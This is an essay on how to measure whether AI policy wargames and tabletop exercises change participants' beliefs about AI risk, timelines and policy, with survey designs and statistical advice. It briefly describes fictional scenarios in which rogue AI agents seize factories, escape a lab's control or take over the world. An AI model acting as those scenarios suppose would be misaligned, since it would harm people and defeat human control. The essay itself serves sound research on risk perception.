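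The US player also admitted to wavering throughout between portraying a realistic administration and playing an altruist who had somehow got into government. The player objected that the rules allowed one team to win or everyone to lose, but did not allow everyone to win together. China's player, who had played before, came away thinking that opportunists who hide their intentions can beat leaders who are open about their good intentions. This is a strategic insight, but the player had acted on it in the game by omitting a promise not to hack from a redrafted treaty, which the US signed in a hurry without noticing. The player guessed that real Chinese politicians were less calculating about foreign influence and more concerned with keeping power at home.

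Written accounts also let outsiders check what organisers remember. According to the facilitator's summary of this game, China ended up with a decisive advantage and chose to spend years checking the safety of its AI before fully deploying it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later reported that no team in their games had delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The two statements may be compatible, since China had no serious rival left and could take its time, or the game may not be among the 43 that the researchers reviewed.

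Another player of the AI Futures exercise judged the session unrealistic because it had started with an optimistic mix of values for the AI. Doubts like this are fairly common in players' accounts, while reports that a game changed nothing are much rarer. Some players, including the one who acted for Alphabet, mostly describe their tactics and do not discuss their beliefs about AI. Their accounts should not count as reports of no change, because nobody had asked them about their beliefs.

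### The AGI × Animals wargame

The most detailed published reflections from a single group come from people whose main concern is animals. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame*, posted in October 2025, describes a session the organisation ran in Warsaw in September, just before CARE, an animal advocacy conference. Sentient Futures, which works for the future welfare of all sentient beings, wanted to know whether the animal movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly.

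The organisers adapted the AI Futures exercise, running it once unchanged to learn the mechanics and once with a new scenario about animals, before making further changes for Warsaw. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement took part, chosen for their potential influence on its direction. They played four rounds in pairs over three hours. The organisers matched people's expertise to roles representing governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media.

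The scenario opened in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for farming caged chickens domestically and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

The advocates' usual methods did badly. Their huge campaigns against the Chinese system in Africa had little effect on consumers, who could buy cheap chicken. A strike by vegan employees at an AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming worked until AGI made them replaceable and the US government ordered their dismissal. The US government also banned cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) in the first round and stripped some organisations of their charitable status. The movement did gain hundreds of millions of dollars from sympathetic AI company employees who had become rich. By the last round, the United States and China were close to a world war.

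The organisers asked players what had felt realistic, what had broken and what could be better, and published paraphrases of seven replies. The clearest report of a changed belief came from a player who said that campaigns had lost their force because they had no time to work. This made the player more inclined to think that the chance to influence the future for animals was closing fast. The player's account includes the belief, the direction in which it changed and the cause, but the speed that convinced the player was part of the scenario.

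Other players said what they would do differently. One felt that the animal organisations had been badly underprepared and should work out strategies beforehand, then use such games to test them. Another wanted the movement to concentrate on what will work in the next five years instead of relying on what had worked in the past ten. A third saw more room to cooperate with farm technology companies on reducing suffering, but found it deeply unsatisfying to depend on that alone. These are strategic insights, and some come close to policy preferences for the movement. The remaining replies were about the unpredictable effects of rogue actors, how both animal versions of the game had ended the same way, and how sad the game had made one player.

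None of the seven players gave a probability of an AI catastrophe or a date for AGI. Sentient Futures sent players a feedback form after the game but has published no figures from it, so we don't know how many of the 19 agreed with any of these views. The organisers chose and paraphrased the replies, and may have left out players who had learned little.

News after a game can also affect players' answers. During the game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president. The next day, the American political activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in real life. The organisers say that events that had seemed outrageous in the game came to feel less implausible, partly because of the killing. A player who filled in the form after hearing the news might well have rated political violence as more likely, and nobody could have separated the effect of the game from that of the news. Organisers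 can avoid this problem by collecting the written reflections before players leave the room.

The organisers say that the game is a starting point for exploring strategies, not a prediction. But they also write that building relationships with AI companies "proved essential", which was true only in one imagined future. If they ran the game again, they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the AI race, which suggests that some of the war and national rivalry came from the exercise they had adapted. At least one reader who had apparently not played also got a new idea from the write-up, that governments could brand animal advocates as terrorists, so reading about a game may have some of the same effects as playing it.

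### What university megagames recorded

University researchers have run larger games about AI and collected data on them more systematically, but the data concern different beliefs. HvA's *Age of Intelligence*, by the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, describes a three-hour megagame held on 3 December 2024. Thirty students, lecturers and other staff formed five teams representing major powers and technology companies, with an environmental activist and an investigative journalist as extra roles. In one of the nine rounds, a cyberattack grounded all air traffic, so teams could no longer send representatives across the room to negotiate.

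The organisers interviewed players afterwards. Players often mentioned "chaos", and not always as a complaint. One suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to pursue. That is an insight about how people behave under pressure, and it can be traced to the game, which gave every team such goals. AI risk did come up in the game, as one dilemma was whether a country should share its AI safety methods with competitors to prevent a possible catastrophe. But the researchers were studying players' understanding of AI ethics, and they promised to report how it had changed in a later post. The interview remarks in this post don't cover how likely players thought a catastrophe was.

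RAi UK's *Gaming Ethics Across Borders* summarises a British and Australian project that Oli Buckley of Loughborough University led between January and March 2026. The team adapted an existing megagame for research and ran it in both countries with the same scenarios, which dealt with misinformation, fairness and how far to trust recommendations from AI. The players were students, researchers and practitioners interested in AI, digital technology or behavioural science. The project produced two comparable datasets, each with qualitative and quantitative data.

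According to RAi UK, participants consistently reported that the game had enabled them to think more critically about trust, fairness, accountability and human oversight. This change is self-reported, and the summary does not include the number of participants who reported it or the distribution of their answers. It also does not cover catastrophic risk or timelines. The project is still a useful precedent for organisers of AI futures games because it used the same game and data collection instruments at sites on opposite sides of the world. An organiser could do the same with questions about risk.

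### Who writes about a game

People who were struck by a game are more likely to write about it than people who were bored by it. The first 30 sessions of the AI Futures exercise alone would have filled between 240 and 420 player places, but only a handful of players have published reflections. Even if all of them had changed their minds completely, more than nine in ten players could still have been unaffected.

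The few who write also differ from the rest in that many already have an audience or a reason to address one. Adler's post leads to his newsletter, the Washington player's essay invites readers to subscribe, and the designer who tested *The Endgame* was looking for collaborators on a new version. A session that ends in disaster also makes a better opening for an essay than one in which the players negotiate sensibly. Some players can't write freely because many sessions forbid them to reveal who said what. The player who compared the two AI Futures variants withheld their own role for this reason, so readers can't judge how far the role shaped the lessons they drew.

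Several of these writers criticise the games sharply, so the bias doesn't only favour enthusiasts. A strong objection is probably also a reason to write. Players who found the session pleasant and forgot about it, or whose views didn't change, are less likely to have written about it. Organisers therefore can't use an essay about a change of mind to estimate how common such changes are.

The joint Intelligence Rising account comes closer to solving the problem, because several people described the same session and one player's mistake helped explain what another learned. Organisers could go further by publishing the reflections of everyone in a session, with permission and without names, along with the number of players who wrote nothing. Readers would learn more about a game's usual effect from ten players' short notes, including three left blank, than from one player's essay, however vivid.

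## Separating officials' in-game decisions from their own policy views

Serving officials seldom publish essays about the games they play. The organisers usually write a report instead, and readers have to infer the officials' views from the group's recommendations. RAND's reports on its "Day After AGI" exercises are the largest collection of this kind. In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, players wanted the US government to be able to shut down particular robots, vehicles and control systems, and they called cooperation with China vital to dealing with a rogue AI. This doesn't prove that American security experts favour shutdown switches or closer ties with China, because the players gave this advice as members of a fictional committee facing a fictional attack.

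### Why advice in a game is not a policy preference

A player's advice depends partly on the office she represents. Someone acting as Treasury secretary might resist a shutdown that would freeze payments, even if she would personally accept the disruption.

A player's in-game decision also depends on the scenario. By the second turn of the Robot Insurgency, the rogue AI agents have begun to take over factories. A player who thinks the chance of this is one in a thousand can still recommend drastic measures once the facilitator tells her it has happened. Whether she wants the real government to pay for shutdown switches this year depends on how likely she thinks the attack is and what else the money could buy.

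Some groups also "backcast", asking what people could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it. This is closer to a question about present policy, but it still assumes the crisis will come, so it leaves out the downsides of preparing for one that never happens. In the two Robot Insurgency runs where players used backcasting to discuss shutdown switches, they raised concerns about security and civil rights. A private vote on the switches might therefore have been more divided than players' wish for them during the crisis suggests.

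Players are also responding to options written by RAND's staff. They can suggest others, but the discussion starts from that list. The committee then advises the president as a body, which can conceal disagreement. In two of the runs, players argued about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some favoured this as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems needed to end the crisis. They didn't settle the argument, but both groups agreed that the government needed a plan for public messaging, which people could support even if they wanted opposite messages.

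The format has long emphasized agreement. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, an earlier study of attacks on information systems, used "The Day After" exercises to help develop a national consensus on strategy. A method that helps a group agree is a poor way to find out what each member thinks.

This doesn't mean players were hiding their real opinions. Smith and colleagues report that two of the four Robot Insurgency groups included current or former senior officials playing roles they had direct experience of. These officials may have said exactly what they would say in office. Participants in other groups in the RAND series draw on their own experience to address particular issues instead of playing officials. Their advice is probably closer to their personal views, though it still depends on the scenario.

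### A change between turns

The two turns of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise can look like a before-and-after test. In the first turn, players who suspected China of launching the cyberattack thought it would be an act of war, requiring a firm response to deter further moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought the two responses were incompatible.

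When the second turn reveals that AI agents carried out the fictional attack, a player may switch from confronting China to cooperating with it. She has learned a new fact about the scenario, and her general view of China may not have changed. When players review their first decisions at the end of the game, they show what they would have done differently in it, but not what they thought about AI before they arrived.

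### Three findings that reports run together

A report on an exercise can contain three kinds of finding about its players:

- A group recommendation is what the players, in their roles, advised the government to do in the scenario.
- A capability gap is something that the players needed and thought the government lacked, such as a way to identify an attacker quickly.
- A personal belief is what a named or anonymous individual, speaking for herself after the game, thinks about AI risk, timelines or policy.

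Reports blur these findings partly because they use "participants" for all three. "Participants wanted a back channel to China" could mean that the committee advised setting one up, that the capability was missing, or that the people in the room personally favored one.

The way organisers collect evidence adds to the confusion. RAND's notetakers record capabilities even when the discussion only implies that they would be useful. Analysts who watched the exercises then compare the notes from several runs and decide which issues mattered most. Suppose a player asks whether the government could shut down only the riskiest robots. The notetaker records an interest in targeted shutdowns, and an analyst concludes that the government should consider developing the capability. If a newspaper then reports that officials want shutdown switches, it presents a question asked in role as the officials'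 own opinion.

RAND's method suits its aim of preparedness. Smith and colleagues are also fairly careful, calling their findings an initial view and saying that their list of capabilities reflects only what came up in these exercises. Citing the list as a poll of officials' own policy views would be a mistake.

### What RAND recorded

RAND's 52 exercises up to October 2025 totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 700 places in two-hour sessions. Girven describes the resulting data as discussions, decisions and moments of hesitation, and says the exercises show where experts' intuitions converge and diverge. Notes of a conversation can suggest this, but RAND could have counted the disagreements if it had asked each player to answer a few questions alone.

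The Robot Insurgency report covers four runs, held over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the mix varied a lot between runs. In one run, all 11 players had government experience, while in another, 11 of the 12 were analysts, nine of them junior. The report pools the groups, so readers usually can't tell whether a view came from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst. Smith and colleagues describe no survey of the players and no measurement before play.

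*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) comes closest to describing individual beliefs, though it covers a different scenario. It summarises six runs in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have crossed the threshold first and asks for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players' advice also depended on how long they thought they had to act and whether they expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage.

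RAND's game provides useful evidence about how beliefs affect recommendations, but it does not show how the game affected beliefs. The players may have arrived with their views on safety, formed them during the discussion or adopted them for the role. RAND would have needed to know what each player thought beforehand to separate these possibilities. The scenario also makes some policies more attractive than usual. For instance, players often favoured relaxing energy regulations to help AI companies, but they had just heard that China intended to build AGI within a year.

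*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest single set of runs, with 119 participants in ten exercises. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. How to interpret this ranking depends on whether it comes from 119 written judgements or from analysts' notes of the discussion.

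Players in these exercises also debated whether AI is a "force multiplier" that worsens existing biological threats or a "game changer" that creates new ones. Because this question is about the real world, players could answer it as themselves before and after the exercise. A player whose answer changed would have changed her mind about the risk, whatever her character recommended.

The influence of a role is especially clear in the European exercises, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. The officials played Cabinet members responding to FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Their government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. A player who hesitated may have been accurately portraying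 a minister's embarrassment while privately believing that governments should restrict such models at once.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model that anyone could download and run, so the government lost most of its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent experts to evaluate AI models, and better information from developers. They also report that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. Germany, the Netherlands and France may really lack such an assessment, or the gap may exist only in the game. An organiser could find out by asking the officials, out of role, whether their own agencies have one, and by checking the answers.

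RAND also uses exercises as one source among several, which makes it harder to trace a claim to its origin. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five exercises with a literature review and interviews with people in business and civil society. Anyone citing a preference from such a report should check whether it came from an interviewee, who was asked for their own views, or from a player in role.

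### When the conclusion belongs to the organisers

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They considered five scenarios for 2030, from a stall in AI progress to a "rogue" superintelligence that nobody can control. They seem to have discussed these without assigned roles, so their comments probably reflected their own views more closely than the comments of RAND's players did.

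It is hard to tell which of the published conclusions the participants agreed with. In the summary report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the workshop's "overarching finding" was that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. They drew their key messages from background literature as well as the discussions. They also list recommendations that participants raised, including a worldwide bar on developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, but one person could have raised this and the other 29 could have opposed it. The organisers invited participants to comment on a draft, but state that the final report does not necessarily reflect everyone's views.

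Even if every participant supported the main finding, we would learn little about how dangerous or how near they thought AGI was. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence in the next five years is only 5%. A participant who accepted this argument could support the recommendation while thinking AGI was probably decades away.

The organisers also sent out a background paper in advance, and they deliberately chose mostly extreme scenarios, which they considered harder and more neglected. A survey on the morning of the workshop would have missed any effect of the paper, so the first survey should go out with the invitation, before participants do the reading.

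Briefings on the day of a game create the same difficulty. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants first discussed the institute's research on AI risks, then played the CIA, the State Department, China and others. They had to respond to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese AGI. Anyone who left more worried might have been persuaded by the research discussed beforehand rather than by the game.

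The institute's staff concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. They also quote one attendee, Peter Huang, as saying that no plan existed for any of these contingencies and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. Huang was stating his own belief, but it concerns preparedness, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. There is no record of whether he already held it before attending, and the organisers chose which remark to publish.

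When a report says "we", readers can mistake the organisers' conclusion for one shared by everyone who took part. After an exercise on AI and biological threats at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, wrote that "our discussions led us to the conclusion" that pragmatic solutions exist (NTI, 2025). In the same passage, "we" refers to the people who convened the leaders and challenged them with the scenario. The conclusion is therefore the organisers', and the leaders who played may not share it.

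The table compares what is known about each exercise. For the last three RAND entries, it relies on RAND's published summaries.

| Exercise | Main findings | Survey of players | Measured before play | Personal beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | Recommendations and capability gaps | None described | Nothing | None |
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | Recommendations, gaps and the judgements behind them | No mention | No mention | Views voiced in play, without numbers |
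| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | Key issues and capability gaps | No mention | No mention | None |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir and colleagues) | Key issues and capability gaps | No mention | No mention | None |
| Ottawa workshop (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | Recommendations by the authors and participants | No mention in the preface or executive summary | No mention there | None attributed to individuals there |
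| Washington simulation (IST) | The organisers' conclusion | No mention | No mention | One attendee's remark |

Only the Washington account attributes a belief to someone speaking for himself, and it does not show that the exercise changed that belief. The other accounts are better evidence of what governments may need than of what officials think.

### Rating the same policies out of role

Many organisers already hand out a form after an exercise, but it usually doesn't cover players' views on policy. *TTX Feedback*, from the American research centre Sandia National Laboratories, is typical. After an exercise about radioactive contamination of food and farming, players use it to rate from 1 to 5 whether the event was well organised, whether the scenario was realistic and whether their agency could discuss and improve its capabilities.

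Players' opinions are simpler to measure than an agency's performance, because players can report their opinions directly. DomPrep, a publication on disaster preparedness, points out that the results of tabletop exercises are hard to assess quantitatively because players talk about what they would do instead of doing it, but this is a difficulty in measuring performance.

The remedy is to ask each player, out of role, to rate the same list of policies before and after the exercise. The organiser can draw the list from the exercise itself, as long as each item is something that a real government could do now. The RAND and CIGI reports suggest several candidates:

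- require makers of networked robots and vehicles to build in physical shutdown switches
- set up a back channel with China for incidents involving rogue AI
- pay for experts who can evaluate AI models independently of their developers
- relax energy regulations for companies building AI
- bar anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable

The list should include policies that appeal to people who disagree with one another, so that players cannot easily guess which answers the organiser would like. Players rate each policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). They should also rate the policies once in role, at the end of the final turn, to show how far the character's advice differs from the player's own opinion.

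Suppose the player acting as Treasury secretary rates shutdown switches 2 before the exercise, 5 in role while factories are under attack, and 3 after the debrief. A normal report would record only her support during the crisis. Comparing her first and last ratings shows that her own view shifted by one point, from opposition to indecision. She might rate the back channel with China 4, 5 and 4. She argued strongly for it in the game, but the game did not change her view. The remaining steps, such as wording the questions precisely and linking each person's answers, are the same as for any before-and-after survey.

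A short list would take a few minutes each time, which fits even RAND's two-hour format. Persuading officials to answer may be harder. A serving official may not want a written record of disagreement with government policy, and in a group of 11, people might easily guess which sheet belongs to the only former deputy secretary. Organisers could let players use a code instead of a name, and publish only the combined results of several runs. RAND could have done this for the ten Viral Uplift exercises, which had 119 players in total.

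The questionnaire should also specify whether it is asking for officials' personal views or their professional advice, because many are used to stating their department's position whatever they think of it. The same person could answer "What do you personally want the government to do?" and "What would you advise your own minister to do?" differently. The personal question is the better measure of whether the game changed an official's mind, but the question about advice may be a better guide to whether the game will affect policy. An organiser can ask either or both, but should ask the same ones before and after the game.

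## Asking the same questions before and after

A matched before-and-after survey of players' risk estimates, timelines or policy preferences has five steps.

1. Fix the outcome. Decide which belief the game might change and write it down before the session. An organiser who collects twenty answers and then looks for one that moved will usually find one.
2. Word the question once. Use the same words, answer format and order both times, because small differences can matter more than any game. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events are nearly the same, but the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance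 of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.
3. Link each person's answers. Each player can draw a numbered card, keep it and write the number on both sheets. Without this link, an organiser can only compare group averages, which may stay the same when half the players move up and half move down. Players should not see their first answers when they give their second, since some would repeat them to appear consistent.
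4. Ask for the first time before the briefing, and before any advance reading.
5. Decide whether the second survey comes before or after the debrief, and report which.

The fourth step involves a compromise, because a survey sent with the invitation reaches players before they have read anything but leaves more time for the news to change their minds. Answers can drift even without a game. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports asking 264 members of its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, then asking them again nine months later. 15% raised their forecast by more than one point on a scale that goes up to 10, and 11% lowered it by more than one. A gap of about a week should be short enough for most purposes.

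The timing of the fifth step depends on what the organiser wants to know. Asking before the debrief measures the effect of play alone, but players may still be half in role and don't yet know what the other teams did in secret. Asking afterwards measures the effect of the whole session, including anything the facilitator said at the end. In Intelligence Rising, for instance, facilitators use the debrief to stress that experts disagree about the pace of AI, so a player whose timeline shortened during play might lengthen it again. It is usually better to ask at the end of the debrief, because players go home with the beliefs they hold then. An organiser with many sessions could toss a coin before each one to decide whether to ask before or after the debrief, which would also show what the debrief contributes.

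### A question about risk

A good question about risk specifies an event, a date and a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, which it describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), offers a model that an organiser could adapt as follows:

"What is the probability that, before 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than one person in ten worldwide within a five-year period? Please answer once assuming that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and once assuming that it is rapid."

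The institute described each scenario to its panel. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The figures for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

The condition matters because a game can change someone's overall estimate without changing how dangerous she thinks any particular future is. Suppose a player agrees with the median expert and, for simplicity, considers only these two scenarios. Before the game, she thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, so her overall estimate is 4%. After four hours of play in which AI advances rapidly, she thinks the chance is 75%, so her overall estimate is 8%. An organiser who asked only for the overall figure would report that the game had doubled her estimate of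 the danger, when it had only changed how fast she expects AI to progress.

Answers also depend on which event the question asks about. A player who thinks AI might take control of the world but leave most people alive could give a low answer to the question about deaths. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers they surveyed about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording covers both outcomes, so an answer doesn't show which one the respondent has in mind. If a game often ends with AI in charge and people still alive, the organiser should ask about death and loss of control separately.

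Players should write a number instead of ticking a range, because a range can hide large changes in small probabilities. A player who moves from 0.1% to 4% has changed her mind a great deal, but she would tick "under 5%" both times. The way people express small probabilities also affects their answers. Grace and colleagues report that Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers asked in a different way and gave examples of the odds of rare events. So if the first survey asks for a percentage, the second should too, instead of asking "1 in how many?"

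### A question about timelines

For timelines, the organiser should ask for three dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts by what year they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". An organiser could use the same format with a more recent definition:

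"By what year do you think there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that a company will sell an AI system that does almost all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10% of that occupation? For each probability, write a year or 'never'."

This simplifies the definition of AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel in spring 2026. In the full version, the AI must outperform these professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

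Asking for three dates reveals changes that a single date would miss. The Intelligence Rising facilitators believe players come to appreciate how uncertain AI progress is. If they are right, the gap between the 10% and 90% dates should widen. A player who answers 2030, 2040 and 2070 before the game and 2028, 2040 and 2090 afterwards has the same median but is less sure of it.

Some pitfalls are specific to dates:

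- People who receive years and supply probabilities give later forecasts than people who receive probabilities and supply years. Grace and colleagues assigned their respondents to one format or the other at random. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the first case and 17 in the second. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put their questions to 49 people who had also answered in 2016. The predicted date seemed to have moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was statistically significant only among the answers in one of the two formats. Organisers should choose one format and keep to it.
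- Means are unreliable because one distant date can outweigh everyone else's. In one of Müller and Bostrom's groups, the median 50% date was 2048 and the mean was 2092. An answer of "never" can't enter a mean at all. It is better to report the median and count how many players moved earlier, moved later or stayed put.
- Published baselines may be answers to a slightly different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which that expert considers 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore closer to 40%. A player who writes 2050 as her 50% date is more confident of early AGI than the expert she seems to agree with.

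### Policies and what they cost

Most people will support a safety measure if it appears to be free. A policy question should therefore name an option and its cost, such as "Should the government require makers of networked robots to build in physical shutdown switches, if this added 5% to the price of every robot?" The 5% is only an illustration, and an organiser would need a defensible estimate. Players can answer on the five-point scale already described.

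The main drawback of a policy on the AI race is often what rivals do in the meantime. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. That assumption removes the fear of falling behind, which dominates most AI futures games. An organiser could ask separately about a pause that all countries observe and one that only the player's own country observes. A player who has watched a rival break a treaty might still support the first and turn against the second, which could look like indecision if the organiser asked only about "slowing down AI".

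### An 18-risk questionnaire

Organisers who would rather not write new questions can reuse those from a survey led by Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the Intelligence Rising facilitators. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), he and his colleagues asked AI experts and registered American voters to rate 18 risks, from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation, using one slider for likelihood and another for impact. They ran the survey in October 2023 and published the data, so organisers have a baseline for each group. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and also favoured slower AI development.

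This questionnaire is especially useful for AI futures games because it covers a range of risks. The Intelligence Rising facilitators noticed that players' concerns shifted from privacy and disinformation to catastrophe as a game went on. If the shift lasts, players' ratings of the catastrophic risks should rise more than their other ratings. If all 18 ratings rise by about the same amount, players may just feel more anxious about AI in general, or may have guessed that the organiser wants them to be worried.

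But players have to set 36 sliders, two for each of 18 risks, both before and after the game. With so many comparisons, one or two will probably pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so organisers should name in advance the few that matter. The baselines are also three years old, and much has happened in AI since. The two policy questions, on who should oversee AI and how fast it should develop, don't mention any downsides, so organisers should replace them with their own.

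*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a newer list of 24 risks. It is a Delphi study, a type of survey that usually asks experts to reconsider their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The study's descriptions of each level of severity could help an organiser define terms such as "catastrophic". But estimating a range of severities for each risk would take players too long, and the study has no sample of the general public to compare them with.

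### Why percentage points mislead

Subtracting a player's risk estimate before the game from the estimate afterward treats a move from 5% to 10% as equal to a move from 50% to 55%, though the first doubles the estimate and the second raises it by only a tenth.

Log-odds correct for this. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

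log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 | |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.00 | |
| 55% | 1.222 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

By this measure, the first player's estimate moved almost four times as far as the second's. Probability theory gives a reason to prefer log-odds. If someone learns something that is twice as likely to be true in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't, her odds of catastrophe should double, whatever they were before. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, but it adds about 4.5 percentage points to an estimate of 5% and about 17 to an estimate of 50%. The change in log-odds therefore measures how strongly the game affected a player's belief, as if the game were evidence.

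Log-odds have weaknesses too. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so players need an instruction such as "if you think it is almost impossible, write the smallest number you believe". Very small answers can also dominate an average. A player who writes 0.01% before the game and 0.1% afterwards has moved 2.3 in log-odds, more than three times as far as a player who went from 5% to 10%, and may only have been careless with zeros. Percentage points are still the right measure of the stakes, because an extra five points of risk means the same number of expected deaths wherever it starts. Organisers should report both measures, along with how many players moved up, moved down or did not move.

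### A survey at a Harvard book event

The closest published example of a matched survey on AI risk comes from a lecture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. About 180 people attended the event on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

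Attendees answered anonymously on their phones. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment, said how confident they were, and rated their agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares adapted the first question from the survey by Grace and colleagues, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They matched the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys, about half the audience. The other half may have reacted differently.

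The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

#### Seven boxes

The 6 points are an average, and no single attendee could have been recorded as moving by that amount. Attendees chose among seven boxes: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares replaced each box with its midpoint, so the smallest change they could record was 10 points, and a move between adjacent middle boxes counted as 20. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would appear to have moved 20 points, while someone who went from 41% to 59% would appear not to have moved.

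The boxes also explain why the paper's headline result looks so large. Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but a median computed from boxes can only move by whole boxes, and this one moved up by one. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%.

#### A test in one direction

Kestin and Soares used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the upward ones outweigh the downward ones by more than chance would likely produce. They tested only for a rise. If the change is in the expected direction, such a one-sided test gives about half the p-value of a two-sided test. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real shift.

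Using a two-sided test makes little difference to the main result. If each of the 35 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 6, in either direction, would happen about once in 8,500 tries. The choice of test matters more for the smaller groups. For people who already knew a great deal about the subject, the one-sided p-value is 0.023, so a two-sided one would be close to the usual limit of 0.05. For self-described experts, Kestin and Soares tested for a fall instead, and they seem to have chosen that direction after seeing the data. An organiser should use a two-sided test, since a game could plausibly reassure people as well as alarm them.

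The paper also gives likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The ratio for the whole group is 3,734 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because Kestin and Soares chose the favoured hypothesis to fit the result after seeing it. The ratio for the experts is 4 to 1, which this method always gives for two people who both move down.

#### Newcomers and experts

How far people moved depended on how much they already knew. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

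| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
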